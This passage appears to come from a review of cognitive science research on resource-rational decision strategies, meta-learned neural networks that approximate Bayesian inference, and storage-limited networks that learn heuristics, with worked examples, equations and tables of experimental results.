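People used all four strategies and mostly shifted between them as the calculations predicted. When the stakes were higher, they used SAT-TTB less and SAT-TTB+ more. When one outcome was much more probable than the rest, they used take-the-best more.

Krueger and colleagues' participants also often picked a gamble without looking at any payoffs, which the calculated policies never did. They guessed most when the outcomes were about equally probable, where the calculated policy usually checked several payoffs. Overall, they gathered too little information. Lieder and Griffiths's participants, however, gathered too much when they could have won more by not looking at all, so people don't consistently think too much or too little.

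Clicks show which payoffs a person saw, and in what order, but not how the person used them. Someone who opens every box might multiply each payoff by its probability and add the results, as weighted adding requires, or might just avoid the gamble with the worst payoff.

### Planning by clicking

Researchers can study planning in a similar way, using a task in which people click to reveal rewards before they choose a route. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced this task, and Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) used it in four experiments. Participants guided a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three moves. Each of the 16 locations on the way hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on locations to reveal these values before they moved, but had to wait three seconds after each click.

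The clicks matter because a finished route reveals very little about how someone planned it. The web had only eight routes but more than 2.7 billion possible click orders.

The researchers compared the optimal model with 48 heuristic models. Each heuristic model used one of three search orders: nearest locations first, one complete route at a time, or the most promising route first. It could also include any of four shortcuts: stopping when a route is good enough, stopping when one route is well ahead, abandoning routes that look bad, or ignoring distant locations. Each heuristic model had between three and nine adjustable parameters. Leaving aside parameters for random errors, the optimal model had one, the cost of a click.

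An agent following the best policy can seem to use one of these shortcuts even though the policy has no such rule. Suppose a click on the first location of a branch reveals −10. The later locations are worth 0 on average, so the branch's expected value is now −10, and the agent does better to look elsewhere. An observer might conclude that the agent abandons any branch that starts badly, but it might return to this one if all the others turned out just as badly, which a fixed rule for abandoning branches would not allow.

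People's clicks were broadly consistent with the optimal model, and no single heuristic model explained them across environments. For example, searching the most promising route first was close to optimal only in some environments. When the researchers changed how the rewards were arranged, people changed their strategies.

People also departed from the best policy in a consistent way. In most of the experiments, participants could click only on locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, so they had to plan forwards. When the researchers removed this restriction, people still tended to look at locations in the order the spider would reach them, even when another order was better. Callaway and colleagues suggest that the mind has limits their model leaves out. For instance, it may be easier to imagine a journey from its beginning.

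### Looking at snacks

*Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths, 2021) models everyday choices, such as between an apple and an orange, in which people gather information by looking rather than by paying for clicks. In the model, each moment of looking at an item gives the chooser noisy evidence about how much they would like it. The researchers approximated the best policy for where to look next and when to choose.

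They found that it is best to look at items whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. Suppose an apple seems worth 6, give or take 0.5, an orange 5.5, give or take 2, and a biscuit 2, give or take 2. Looking at an item moves its estimate to the top or bottom of its range with equal chance. The orange rises to 7.5 half the time, and choosing it over the apple then gains 1.5, so looking at it is worth 0.75 on average. Looking at the apple or the biscuit is worth nothing, because the apple can't fall below the orange's 5.5 and the biscuit can't rise above 4.

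When there are only two items and both are equally uncertain, the one with the higher value is no more worth looking at, because only the difference between them affects the choice and a closer look at either is equally likely to change it. With three or more items, the worst one becomes less worth looking at. According to Callaway and colleagues, the optimal policy gave a reasonable account of people's eye movements and choices with two items and with three, and of the differences between the two cases.

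### Practising and teaching a strategy

One proposal is that people learn such strategies by reinforcement. A person who clicks on a distant location and then finds a good route becomes more likely to click on distant locations next time. In this view, people learn the value of different kinds of thought the same way they learn the value of actions.

Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, tested whether the right feedback can speed up this learning. In their version of the web, the first step could gain or lose up to 4 points, the second up to 8, and the last either 24 or 48. Each click took away 1 point. Under the best policy, the agent clicks on final destinations until it finds a 48, then goes there immediately without checking the earlier steps, which can add or subtract at most 12 points in total. If there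 is no 48 and several destinations tie for best, the agent works backwards from them.

Many people discovered the first part of this policy through practice alone. In the test after training, participants who had received no feedback started with a final destination in 66.1% of the problems, a proportion that had risen gradually during practice. Scores fell into two clusters. Starting with a final destination raised a person's score by 67 points on a scale where 0 corresponds to a random route and 100 to the best possible average.

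Other participants practised with a computer tutor that gave feedback on each click. The tutor compared the click with the best one available:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

The larger the loss, the longer the participant had to wait. During the wait, the screen showed which locations they should have clicked on. A third group got feedback only on their moves, such as "You should have gone left". After training, all three groups solved test problems without feedback. The table gives their average scores on the same scale from 0 to 100.

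| Test | Feedback on clicks | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of web | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight plan, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight plan, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Web with equal rewards at every step (after training on it) | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Participants who got feedback on their clicks started at the end in 97.7% of the problems on the first test. Those who got feedback on their moves did no better than those who got none. If someone goes left without looking and should have gone right, the correction helps on that web, but they don't learn from it where to look on the next one.

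The benefit was much smaller on the road trip, where people looked up hotel prices and had to end the trip in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so checking those cities first was again a good strategy. People trained with feedback on their clicks did this in 46.3% of the problems, compared with 39.4% in each of the other two groups. This difference was statistically significant, but their small lead in average score over the group with feedback on moves wasn't. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer outside the laboratory, because people there have less reason to connect the two tasks.

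In a further experiment, people who had learned a new strategy kept using it in an environment where it had no particular advantage. They seem to have learned the strategy without learning when to use it. In the terms used for strategy selection, they had no features for predicting where it would work.

Another experiment separated the two parts of the feedback. With both the delay and the advice, participants scored 87.5, compared with 75.8 for practice without feedback. Neither the delay alone (77.7) nor the advice alone (71.8) made a significant difference. The researchers consider the delay especially important because reinforcement needs a penalty, but these results mainly show that the two work together.

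The calculated policies can be too complex to teach directly. In the web with equal rewards at every step, the best policy has a complicated stopping rule, and only 16.8% of trained participants' plans came close to it, up from 0.6% without feedback. The researchers are therefore also developing ways to turn such policies into descriptions that people can follow.

### The dispute over testability

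These studies all use a method that Lieder and Griffiths set out in a 2020 article, published with commentaries and a reply. The researcher describes the problem the mind has to solve, assumes which computations it can perform and how much time or effort each takes, calculates the best strategy, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

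The last step worried several commentators. Christopher Bates, Chris R. Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that nothing limits what a researcher may call a cost, which can be time in one model, memory in another and the effort of communicating in a third. They argued that this freedom invites explanations made up to fit the data, and proposed using a limit on information capacity in every domain. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev wrote that for most experiments it isn't hard to find assumptions that make behaviour look almost rational.

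In the gamble example, the best aspiration level was 84 when each click had a fee of 1 point. If a player settles for 68 instead, one researcher might conclude that the player gathers too little information. Another might argue that each click also takes effort worth 3 points, so the total is 4 points per click and 68 is optimal. This result alone is not enough to tell who is right.

The two explanations make different predictions if the fee changes. If it rises to 5, a player with a hidden cost of 3 should settle for about 55, while a player who always settles for 68 won't change. The hidden cost becomes testable once the researcher has to use the same value for it in a new situation.

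Lieder and Griffiths answer in much the same way. In the original article they had already called revising the assumptions "a double-edged sword". They say researchers should measure the costs independently where possible, and otherwise judge a model by whether it predicts results it wasn't designed to explain. They reject a single measure for all costs, because information capacity limits what the mind can represent but not how much it can compute with a representation. They concede that costs are still hard to measure, and that this can make the models hard to refute in practice.

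Another commentator, Cvetomir Dimov, suggested taking the costs from ACT-R, a computer model of the whole mind that researchers have applied to hundreds of tasks. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed the suggestion but expect such models to leave out some resources. The experiments with clicks offer a more direct solution for at least part of the cost. In the gamble study, the policies used the fee that participants paid, and the comparison went partly against them. The planning study tested the optimal model less strictly, because the researchers estimated the cost of a click from people's behaviour.

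Rahnev mainly objected that the article does not clearly separate a method from a claim about people. To generate hypotheses, a researcher can assume that people use their resources well without believing that they do. But the article also describes people's ways of deciding as "surprisingly resource-rational", which is a claim about people. In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths defended the assumption as a method. They agreed that even a successful model shows only that the assumption is useful, and said proving people rational was never their goal.

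Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus saw the approach as a retreat from the older view that human thinking is optimal. They listed errors that don't look like sensible ways to save effort: people drive drunk, die while taking selfies, and forget to pull their parachute ripcords. Memory training also lets people remember far more than usual, so ordinary forgetting can't be a fixed limit of the brain.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that resource rationality concerns how well a way of thinking does on average across the situations a person is adapted to, so single mistakes can't refute it. They suggest that human memory may be better suited to finding one's way and dealing with other people than to remembering ten-digit numbers. This is a fair answer to a list of mistakes, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody has a list of those situations.

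Rahnev had made the same point about tractability. To calculate the resource-rational strategy, a researcher would have to describe every environment that a person has experienced, and those that shaped the person's ancestors. The reply accepts that nobody has yet solved the problems of testing whether people are resource-rational. It rejects Davis and Marcus's demand that people always strike the best balance between effort and accuracy, because finding that balance is even harder than making the best decision. People have to use heuristics to decide how to think, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes act too quickly or think for too long.

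Researchers can avoid part of this problem in the laboratory, where they choose the rewards and can calculate the best policy for them. But participants bring habits from elsewhere. Although planning forwards wasted clicks in some of the webs, it may be a good habit for everyday plans. To find out, researchers would have to measure how rewards are arranged in those plans. Lieder and Griffiths list measuring natural environments as work still to do.

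## Networks trained on many tasks and the Bayesian optimum, since 2016

The researchers who calculated the best way to plan a route had to know how the rewards were distributed, and could solve only small problems exactly. Another way to find a good policy is to train a neural network on thousands of sample tasks. If training goes well, the network predicts or chooses almost exactly as a Bayesian agent would, without being programmed to do Bayesian inference.

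### How a network becomes a learning algorithm

A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step it combines this list with new input to produce an output and a new hidden state:

(output, new state) = f(input, old state; weights)

In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues trained a neural network on a series of related prediction problems, and it learned each new problem faster than the last. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to tasks in which the network has to earn rewards.

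In one of Duan and colleagues' tasks, the network has to find a target in a maze and gets several attempts. At each step it receives the current view, its last action, the reward for that action, and a signal showing whether the attempt has ended. Its hidden state carries over between attempts at the same maze and resets when a new maze begins.

During slow training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of mazes, so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The aim is the highest total reward over all attempts at a maze, so exploring on the first attempt is worthwhile if it makes the later ones faster. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the balance between exploring and using what is already known is implicit in this aim.

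The trained network's fast adaptation to a new maze happens entirely in its hidden state, because its weights stay fixed. Hitting a dead end leaves the network in a different hidden state than finding the target does, and the same weights turn those two states into different actions.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on pairs of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. It played 20,000 games of 100 pulls, with a new pair each time. They then turned learning off and tested it on 300 new games. When they withheld the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance. With the reward, it lost less than Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws one plausible payout rate for each machine and picks the highest. It lost more than the Gittins index, the optimal fixed score for this kind of problem. (These are averages for the best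 five of 100 training settings.)

In another of their tasks, the network had five pulls on eleven machines. Ten had fixed payouts: one paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which machine paid 5. Trying the ten machines in turn until the good one appears earns 11 on average. The network learned to pull the eleventh first and then the good one four times, which earns 20.55 on average, although the first pull pays less on average than any of the other machines would.

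Duan and colleagues compared total rewards over games of different sizes:

| Game | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network could match or slightly exceed the Gittins index in short games because the index is optimal for endless games in which later rewards count for less, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate the index. In the longest game, the network did clearly worse than the index.

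The algorithm a network learns can differ from the one that trained it. Wang and colleagues showed this with a task that starts with a choice between two moves. Each move usually leads to a different one of two places, but sometimes leads to the other. One place gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. If a reward follows an unusual transition, a player who understands the layout will switch to the other first move, because that move leads to the rewarding place more often. The trained network also switched, even though the simple algorithm that trained its weights has no model of the layout.

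Wang and colleagues noted that this looked like planning with a model, but that other explanations were possible. A later analysis, *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that a network trained this way behaved more like an agent doing Bayesian inference than like one using standard model-based learning.

### Why the lowest average loss requires the Bayesian prediction

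*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training should produce Bayesian behaviour. The argument is easiest to follow for prediction.

Suppose each task is a coin with its own probability of heads, θ. A program draws a coin from the task distribution P(θ) and tosses it several times. Before each toss, the network assigns a probability to each side. Its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave the side that came up, so the loss is small when q is high and large when q is low. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over all coins and tosses.

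1. Let h be the tosses so far. The network receives h but not θ, so it must give the same prediction after h whichever coin produced it.

2. Take all the training sequences that begin with h. The share of them in which side x comes next is

 p(x|h) = Σ P(θ|h) P(x|θ)

 where the sum runs over the coins. This is the Bayesian prediction: each coin's own prediction, weighted by how probable that coin is after h. The program never calculates it. It is just how often x follows h in the long run.

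3. The average loss after h is therefore −Σ p(x|h) ln q(x|h), where the sum runs over the two sides.

4. Subtract the loss of an agent that predicts p itself. What remains is Σ p(x|h) ln[ p(x|h) / q(x|h) ], the KL divergence of q from p.

5. This can't be negative. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, and the two are equal only when z is 1. Putting q/p in place of z gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p = 0. The KL divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals p for both sides of the coin.

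6. The network's total excess loss is the sum of these divergences over all histories, each weighted by how often it occurs. It is zero only if the network gives the Bayesian prediction after every history that can occur.

Binz and colleagues credit the underlying theorem to Aitchison, who proved it in 1975. The same argument works for any kind of observation, not just coin flips.

Now suppose all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the first three tosses are heads. A coin with bias θ gives three heads with probability θ³, which averages 1/4 over all the coins. It gives four heads with probability θ⁴, which averages 1/5. The probability that the fourth toss is also heads is therefore (1/5) / (1/4) = 0.8. In general, the probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, which here gives 4/5.

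| Network's probability of heads after three heads | Average loss on the next toss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.526 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.545 |
| 1 | infinite |

A network that simply copied the observed frequency would answer 1, and a single tail would then cost it an infinite loss.

The task distribution acts as the prior. If half the coins in training are fair and half have two heads, then a coin that lands heads three times in a row is two-headed with probability 8/9, and the best prediction for the next flip is heads with probability about 0.94. The same network, trained with the same algorithm on a different mix of coins, would learn a different rule.

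In a series of coin tosses, a Bayesian agent needs to remember only how many heads and tails have come up. Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its hidden states. The states formed a grid much like a table of these two counts, and the state after heads then tails was close to the state after tails then heads.

In reinforcement learning, the Bayes-optimal policy is by definition the one with the highest average reward over the task distribution, so any network that reaches that average is Bayes-optimal. Reaching the optimum is harder here than in prediction because the network's actions determine what it observes, so its training data change as its policy improves.

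### Comparing the network's insides with the Bayesian agent's

A network could give the same answers as a Bayesian agent but compute them quite differently. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked both the answers and the internal computations on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin, and four were choices between two slot machines. Each task lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each.

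The researchers measured the KL divergence between the Bayesian answer and the network's for predictions, and the difference in reward for slot machines, because several policies can be equally good there. On both measures the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayesian agent. The networks behaved differently from one another early in training, then converged on nearly the same behaviour.

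To compare the internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues adapted the concept of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, such that the two give the same outputs and their states still match after each new input. The researchers trained a separate small network to translate in each direction.

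Translating the trained networks' hidden states into the Bayesian agent's states worked well, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. Nothing in the training penalizes storing the order of the tosses, for example, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads may put the network in two different states even though they give the Bayesian agent the same counts. The agent's state would then not be enough to determine the network's state.

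Similar states alone are weak evidence of a shared structure, because even untrained networks had states that translated well in the slot machine tasks. A large random network tends to reach a different state after every history, so it holds a full record of its input but can't use it. The main evidence for a shared structure is therefore that the outputs also matched after translation.

### When the result holds

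Mikulik and colleagues conclude that a trained network will be Bayes-optimal if it can represent the optimal policy, training converges on that policy, and the test tasks come from the training distribution.

The capacity a network needs depends on the task. Up to 20 tosses of a coin can produce about 2.1 million histories but only 231 pairs of heads and tails counts, so a fairly small memory is enough. Ortega and colleagues point out that in the worst case no two histories are equivalent, so the number of cases the network has to tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the history.

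Training can fail even when a network has enough capacity. When Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins index in the game with 50 machines, they trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, and it performed as well as the index did. The network could represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning hadn't found it. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem guaranteeing that training finds the optimum, although in practice it often comes close.

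Sandbrink and Summerfield describe a clearer failure, in which ordinary training didn't produce networks that adjusted to how much control they had. At each step, a network could either watch a slot machine's result without earning anything or bet without seeing the result. In some games, its bets often went to a machine it hadn't chosen. Watching is useless if this always happens, so the best policy depends on how often the network's choices take effect. Networks with one extra output, trained to predict how much control they had, did adjust, and their behaviour resembled people's.

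The third condition matters because a network learns the regularities of its training tasks. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on pairs of machines whose payout rates always added up to one, so a loss on one machine was evidence that the other had a higher rate. These networks did well on new pairs of this kind but worse than other networks on machines with unrelated rates. However, a mismatch between training and test tasks did not always reduce performance. Networks trained on easy pairs, with rates such as 10% and 90%, did at least as well on pairs with rates of 40% and 60% as networks trained on those harder pairs.

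A network that meets all three conditions is optimal only for average performance on the tasks it was trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such an agent is indifferent to risk, so it values a guaranteed 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 equally. It also treats unfamiliar situations as if their probabilities were known. People often avoid both risk and unknown probabilities, and changing the training can make networks avoid them too.

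The average also leaves out how much computation a network uses. These networks do the same amount of calculation at every step, regardless of how much depends on the answer, so they learn what to conclude from their experience but not how long to compute. Later networks can pause to simulate before they act.

### When the network is too small

A network with too little capacity no longer matches the Bayesian agent, and its errors can resemble people's. Binz and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman, *A theory of learning to infer*, which trained a network on a range of probability problems and varied its number of hidden units. With a single hidden unit, the network reproduced many known human biases, including conservatism (revising beliefs too little given new evidence) and base rate neglect (paying too little attention to how common something was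 to begin with).

A shortage of capacity could cause both of these errors, even though one gives too much weight to prior beliefs and the other too little. Suppose a network judges whether patients have a disease, and it can use only one of two numbers: how common the disease is, or how strongly a test result points to it. It does best to use the test result if it trains on diseases that are all about equally common, with test results that vary widely in strength, and to use the frequency if the diseases range from rare to very common and the tests are weak.

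If a disease affects 10% of patients and a test result favours it by 9 to 1, the two cancel out and the correct probability of disease is 50%. The first network answers 90%, which is base rate neglect. The second answers 10%, which is an extreme form of conservatism. Each network makes the best use of its capacity for the tasks it was trained on, and its error appears when the task is different.

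According to Binz and colleagues, no Bayesian model has yet captured all the biases found in this study and in later work on heuristics. They suggest that Bayesian models have trouble because people adapt their strategy to the context before they get any feedback, which a network trained on suitable tasks can also do.

The number of hidden units is a crude measure of resources. Binz and colleagues treat it as a limit on the computation needed to run an algorithm, not the bits needed to store it. But removing a unit also removes its connections, so a smaller network also takes fewer bits to store. Other researchers have limited storage directly by penalizing the description length of the weights.

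In a commentary, Sanborn, Yan and Tsvetkov (2024) argue that constraining networks is an unwieldy way to study such biases. They would instead train a network to learn the Bayesian prediction, then model the person as drawing a few samples from it, like the airline travellers who acted on a single guess. This approach gives a step-by-step account of the error without retraining the network for every level of capacity.

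### Who chooses the tasks

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz and colleagues proposed replacing Bayesian models with trained networks as the standard for human behaviour. The article appeared with commentaries and a reply, *Meta-learning* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024).

Binz and colleagues' boldest argument concerns what the statistician Leonard Savage called large worlds, where nobody can list all the possibilities and their probabilities. A Bayesian model of insect lengths needs a formula for how lengths vary between and within species, but real lengths also depend on climate, genes and age. A network needs only a large collection of measurements. Binz and colleagues say researchers could train a network on real decision problems, such as the 20 used to test take-the-best, and compare people with it.

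The commentators Calderan and Visalli asked what justifies the choice of training data. They argued that a trained network also has a prior, so it has no important advantage over a Bayesian model. The reply was that the network does have a prior, but drawing samples from a prior is much easier than writing it down. Researchers can collect samples or ask people to produce them.

This answers the practical part of the objection. Someone who can't describe the coins in a drawer can still toss them and train a network on the results. But the network's predictions depend on which coins the drawer holds. After three heads in a row, its predicted probability of another head will be about 0.8 if every bias is equally common, and about 0.94 if half the coins are two-headed and the rest are fair. Anyone who uses the network as a standard of rationality still has to justify the choice of drawer.

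Prat and Lamm wrote that the hard problem for natural and artificial intelligence is what to learn, and that evolution solves it in nature. Binz and colleagues sympathise but don't want to simulate evolution to build a model of the mind. They say they use meta-learning as a tool for building models and make no claim about how people acquire their ways of learning, so a good fit between a trained network and an adult doesn't show that the adult acquired their way of learning as the network did.

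Some evidence on that question comes from the brain. In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex works like one of these networks, in that its connections change slowly and its activity changes quickly. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites an experiment by Hattori and colleagues that fits this proposal. In part of the prefrontal cortex, learning across sessions depended on changes in the connections between cells, while learning within a session depended on the cells' ongoing activity.

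Other commentators objected that the approach has too few constraints. Vriens and colleagues, in *The reinforcement metalearner as a biologically plausible meta-learning framework* (2024), wrote that its models are hard to interpret, are hard to refute, and have an enormous number of free parameters. The reply is that the weights are not free in the usual sense, because training fits them to the task rather than to human data. Researchers can also test each trained network against rival models.

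That is a good answer about the weights, but researchers still choose the training tasks, network size and training time, and they can change any of these if the model fits badly. Critics found the same freedom in resource-rational analysis, where a researcher can revise the assumed costs. Binz and colleagues concede that the framework is harder to refute than any one model, but they think a framework should be judged by whether it generates useful theories.

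Choosing suitable tasks may also not be enough. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* discusses experiments with a game described in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, in which players uncover tiles on a 7-by-7 grid, gaining points for red tiles and losing points for blue ones. People did better when the red tiles followed a simple rule, while networks did better when the tiles had similar statistics but no rule, even if the networks had trained only on grids with a rule. The networks' performance improved and became more human-like when they also had to reproduce people's descriptions of the grids.

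### Tasks written by language models

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to supply the missing task distribution. In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) had a language model generate problems in which a learner sorts items into categories. They report that these problems match the statistics of real ones. They then trained a network on the generated problems and compared it with people.

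The network explained people's choices better than seven other cognitive models in two experiments. The same problems were difficult for the network and for people. With practice, the network relied more on comparing new items with remembered examples, as people also do. It did very well on a standard set of real classification problems, which suggests that it had learned something about real data from the generated tasks.

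Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, extended the method to decisions and to learning how one quantity depends on another. Across 15 experiments, their networks predicted people's individual responses better than several established models.

These results partly answer the objection about training data, because the researchers didn't write the tasks themselves to fit the behaviour they wanted to explain. But a language model learns from what people write, which may differ from what they encounter and may reflect their expectations about how categories work. A network trained on tasks generated by the language model could then resemble people because it has learned their assumptions, whether or not those assumptions suit the world. To tell whether the resemblance comes from these assumptions or from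 the structure of the world, researchers would need tasks sampled directly from everyday life.

Language models are an example of the theorem, as Binz and colleagues point out in their reply. Developers train them to minimise the same logarithmic loss, with a large part of the internet as the task distribution. The Bayesian prediction of the next piece of text again has the lowest possible loss. A language model can often do a new task better after seeing a few examples in its input, even though its weights stay fixed, much as Duan and colleagues' network got better at a maze.

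## Which heuristics appear when the learned algorithm must be short, since 2019

A large enough network trained on enough tasks makes nearly Bayesian predictions. People comparing two films or two shares often seem to do something simpler. Starting in 2019, researchers trained networks with a penalty on the storage they used, and some of these networks learned familiar heuristics. Which heuristic a network learned depended on what information about the options' attributes was available before it made any decisions.

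### When less information predicts better

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz and colleagues, 2022) reviews the earlier evidence. In a 1999 comparison on 20 real-world problems, take-the-best did as well as logistic regression, but the researchers had tested each method partly on cases it had already learned from. When later researchers scored only the predictions for new cases, take-the-best beat every competing method. Psychologists call this a less-is-more effect, because the method that uses less information predicts better.

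The effect depends on the amount of training data. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed one of the 20 problems, which was to use ten attributes, such as the number of bedrooms, to predict which of two houses sold for more. After learning from 20 pairs of houses, take-the-best predicted the remaining pairs better than linear regression did, but after 100 pairs it predicted them worse.

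Regression estimates all ten weights together, so in a small sample it fits chance patterns in those particular houses. Take-the-best only measures how often each attribute predicts correctly by itself. This makes it less likely to fit chance patterns, but more data cannot correct its assumption that one attribute is enough.

How well each heuristic does also depends on the true weights. If four yes-or-no attributes have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, take-the-best always agrees with the full weighted sum, because each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined. Equal weighting tends to do well when the attributes are about equally reliable.

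### The mixed evidence on people

People seem to use heuristics more when information is hard to get. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) classified 72% of participants as users of take-the-best under a heavy memory load, and 56% without one. When all the information is already on the screen, most studies find that people combine several attributes. Glöckner and Betsch (2008) found that people can do this extremely quickly. They argued that experiments in which people must click to reveal information underestimate what people can do, because clicking interferes with automatic processes.

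Similar experiments have also led to opposite conclusions. In the weather prediction task, people see a few tarot cards and learn to predict rain or sunshine. One group of researchers concluded in 2002 that 85% of participants learned only from the patterns with a single card. Another group concluded in 2006 that 86% combined all the cards.

Binz and colleagues propose that the strategy people use depends on what they already know about the attributes. This fits well with a 2009 experiment by Newell and colleagues, in which people switched to equal weighting once they knew whether each attribute counted for or against an option.

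### Charging a network for its storage

Binz and colleagues' network compares two options on four numerical attributes, predicts which is better and then sees the right answer. It does this ten times with the same hidden weights, and then a new task begins with new weights. The chance that option A is better is

P(A is better) = Φ( Σ wᵢxᵢ / (√2 σ) )

Here wᵢ is the true weight of attribute i, xᵢ is A's value on that attribute minus B's, and σ is the amount of random noise in each option's quality. The function Φ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%. The network isn't given the weights, so it estimates them and its uncertainty about them from the feedback so far, and uses both to make the next prediction.

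Training runs over 32 million sample tasks and minimises

loss = average of [ Σ −ln p(right answer) ] + β KL(q, p)

The first part is the prediction loss from the coin example. The second part is a penalty for storage. Training gives each of the network's parameters a range of values instead of an exact one, and q is the distribution over all the parameters. The prior, p, is a distribution the researchers fix before training. Each nat of divergence between q and p adds β to the loss. Training with β = 0 is ordinary meta-learning, and Binz and colleagues call it bounded meta-learned inference when β is above 0.

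Binz (2021) uses the bits-back argument to explain at length, in *Principles of Human Learning*, why this divergence measures storage. Suppose someone wants to send a trained network to a colleague. The prior allows 1,024 equally likely values for one of its parameters, so sending an exact value takes 10 bits. But the network works equally well with any of 64 of these values, so the sender can let six bits of some other message determine which one to send.

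The colleague, who also has the training data, can run the same training algorithm and find which 64 values were acceptable. The sender's choice among them then reveals the six bits. The parameter took ten bits to send but carried six bits of the other message, so its net length is four bits. This equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, log₂(1,024/64). A parameter that needs little precision therefore adds few bits, and one that doesn't matter adds none.

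Binz and colleagues chose a prior under which a very noisy parameter adds little to the charge. The noise grows with the size of the parameter, so it disrupts the network unless the parameter is zero. A heavy charge therefore leaves only a few connections switched on. (The prior's probabilities don't add up to one, so the charge can rank networks by length but can't give an absolute number of bits.)

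This penalty depends on the length of the stored algorithm, however often the agent uses it. In earlier models, policy compression penalizes an agent for how much the situation affects its actions, and a metalevel decision process penalizes every computation. The network does all its optimising during slow learning, so it doesn't have to weigh any penalty while it decides, which avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. Binz applies the same penalty to networks that explore for rewards.

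### What the networks discovered

The researchers trained separate networks for three environments. In the first, the attributes always came in order of importance, but a high value could be good or bad. In the second, high values were always good, but the attributes came in no particular order. In the third, the attributes came in no particular order and a high value could be good or bad.

To find out which strategy a network had learned, they measured how unequal its estimated weights were. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe inequality of income:

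G = Σ Σ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σ wᵢ)

The double sum runs over every ordered pair of attributes, d is the number of attributes, and all weights count as positive. For the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), every difference is 0, so G is 0, which indicates equal weighting. For (1, 0, 0, 0), six of the ordered pairs differ by 1, so G is 6 / (2 × 4 × 1) = 0.75. This is the highest possible value for four attributes and indicates a single-cue strategy. For (4, 2, 1, 1), G is about 0.31.

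| What the network could rely on | With the charge (β = 0.01) | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking of the attributes | Single-cue strategy (G almost at its maximum) | Leans towards a single cue at first, then often combines several |
| Their directions | Equal weighting (G close to 0) | Leans towards equal weighting at first, then weights become less equal |
| Neither | Weighted sums (G anywhere in its range) | Weighted sums |

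A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of knowledge favour different shortcuts. It assumes that the attributes are uncorrelated, although in the simulations they were partly correlated. If high values are always good, adding up the four attributes captures on average about 73% of the variation in quality that the attributes explain. A network can add them up from the first decision, without remembering any feedback.

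If the network has only the ranking, an equal sum captures just 25%, because some attributes are added with the wrong sign. The top attribute alone captures about 61%, and the network only has to learn whether high values of it are good or bad. If the network has neither the ranking nor the directions, an equal sum and a randomly chosen attribute each capture 25%, so neither shortcut is much use.

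### Four groups of students

Binz and colleagues tested these predictions on students at the University of Marburg. Participants saw the attributes of two aliens and predicted which would win a sports competition. Each participant did 30 tasks of ten decisions, with feedback after every decision. The researchers told them that the attributes were in order of importance, that higher values were always better, or neither of these.

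| What participants knew | Attributes | Participants | Correct choices | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | Single-cue strategy, for 23 |
| Directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting, for all 24 |
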